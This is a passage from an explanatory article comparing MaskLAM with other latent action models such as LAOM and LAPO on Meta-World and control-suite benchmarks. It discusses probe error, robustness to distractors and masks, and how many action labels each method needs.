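On Meta-World, MaskLAM did at least as well as LAOM, which used 128,000 action labels in the first stage of training. On the control suite, MaskLAM's probe error was about the same as LAOM's, but its policies were much worse. Fechner and colleagues suggest that labels produce latent actions that are more robust when a policy reaches situations the expert never met. The distractors may also matter, because in their Meta-World tests only the background changes, which a mask can remove. In the control suite, the camera also moves and the agent changes colour, which alters the pixels inside the agent's outline.

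The mismatch between probe error and score suggests that probe error alone may not be enough to judge these models. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) calls accurate reconstruction weak evidence of control, and proposes checking whether a latent action predicts controllable effects and stays stable when the camera or background changes. A linear probe tests less than this, because it shows only that the true action can be recovered from the latent one.

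MaskLAM tolerates imprecise masks. On Meta-World, its probe error stayed below that of LAPO, LAOF and LAPO-Slots even when the masks were shrunk or enlarged by up to three pixels. It also needs fewer labels to translate latent actions into real ones, and about 2,000 were nearly enough on Meta-World. Someone still has to draw a box around the agent in the first frame. In the video of five people walking through a station, that box identifies the person whose actions the model should infer.
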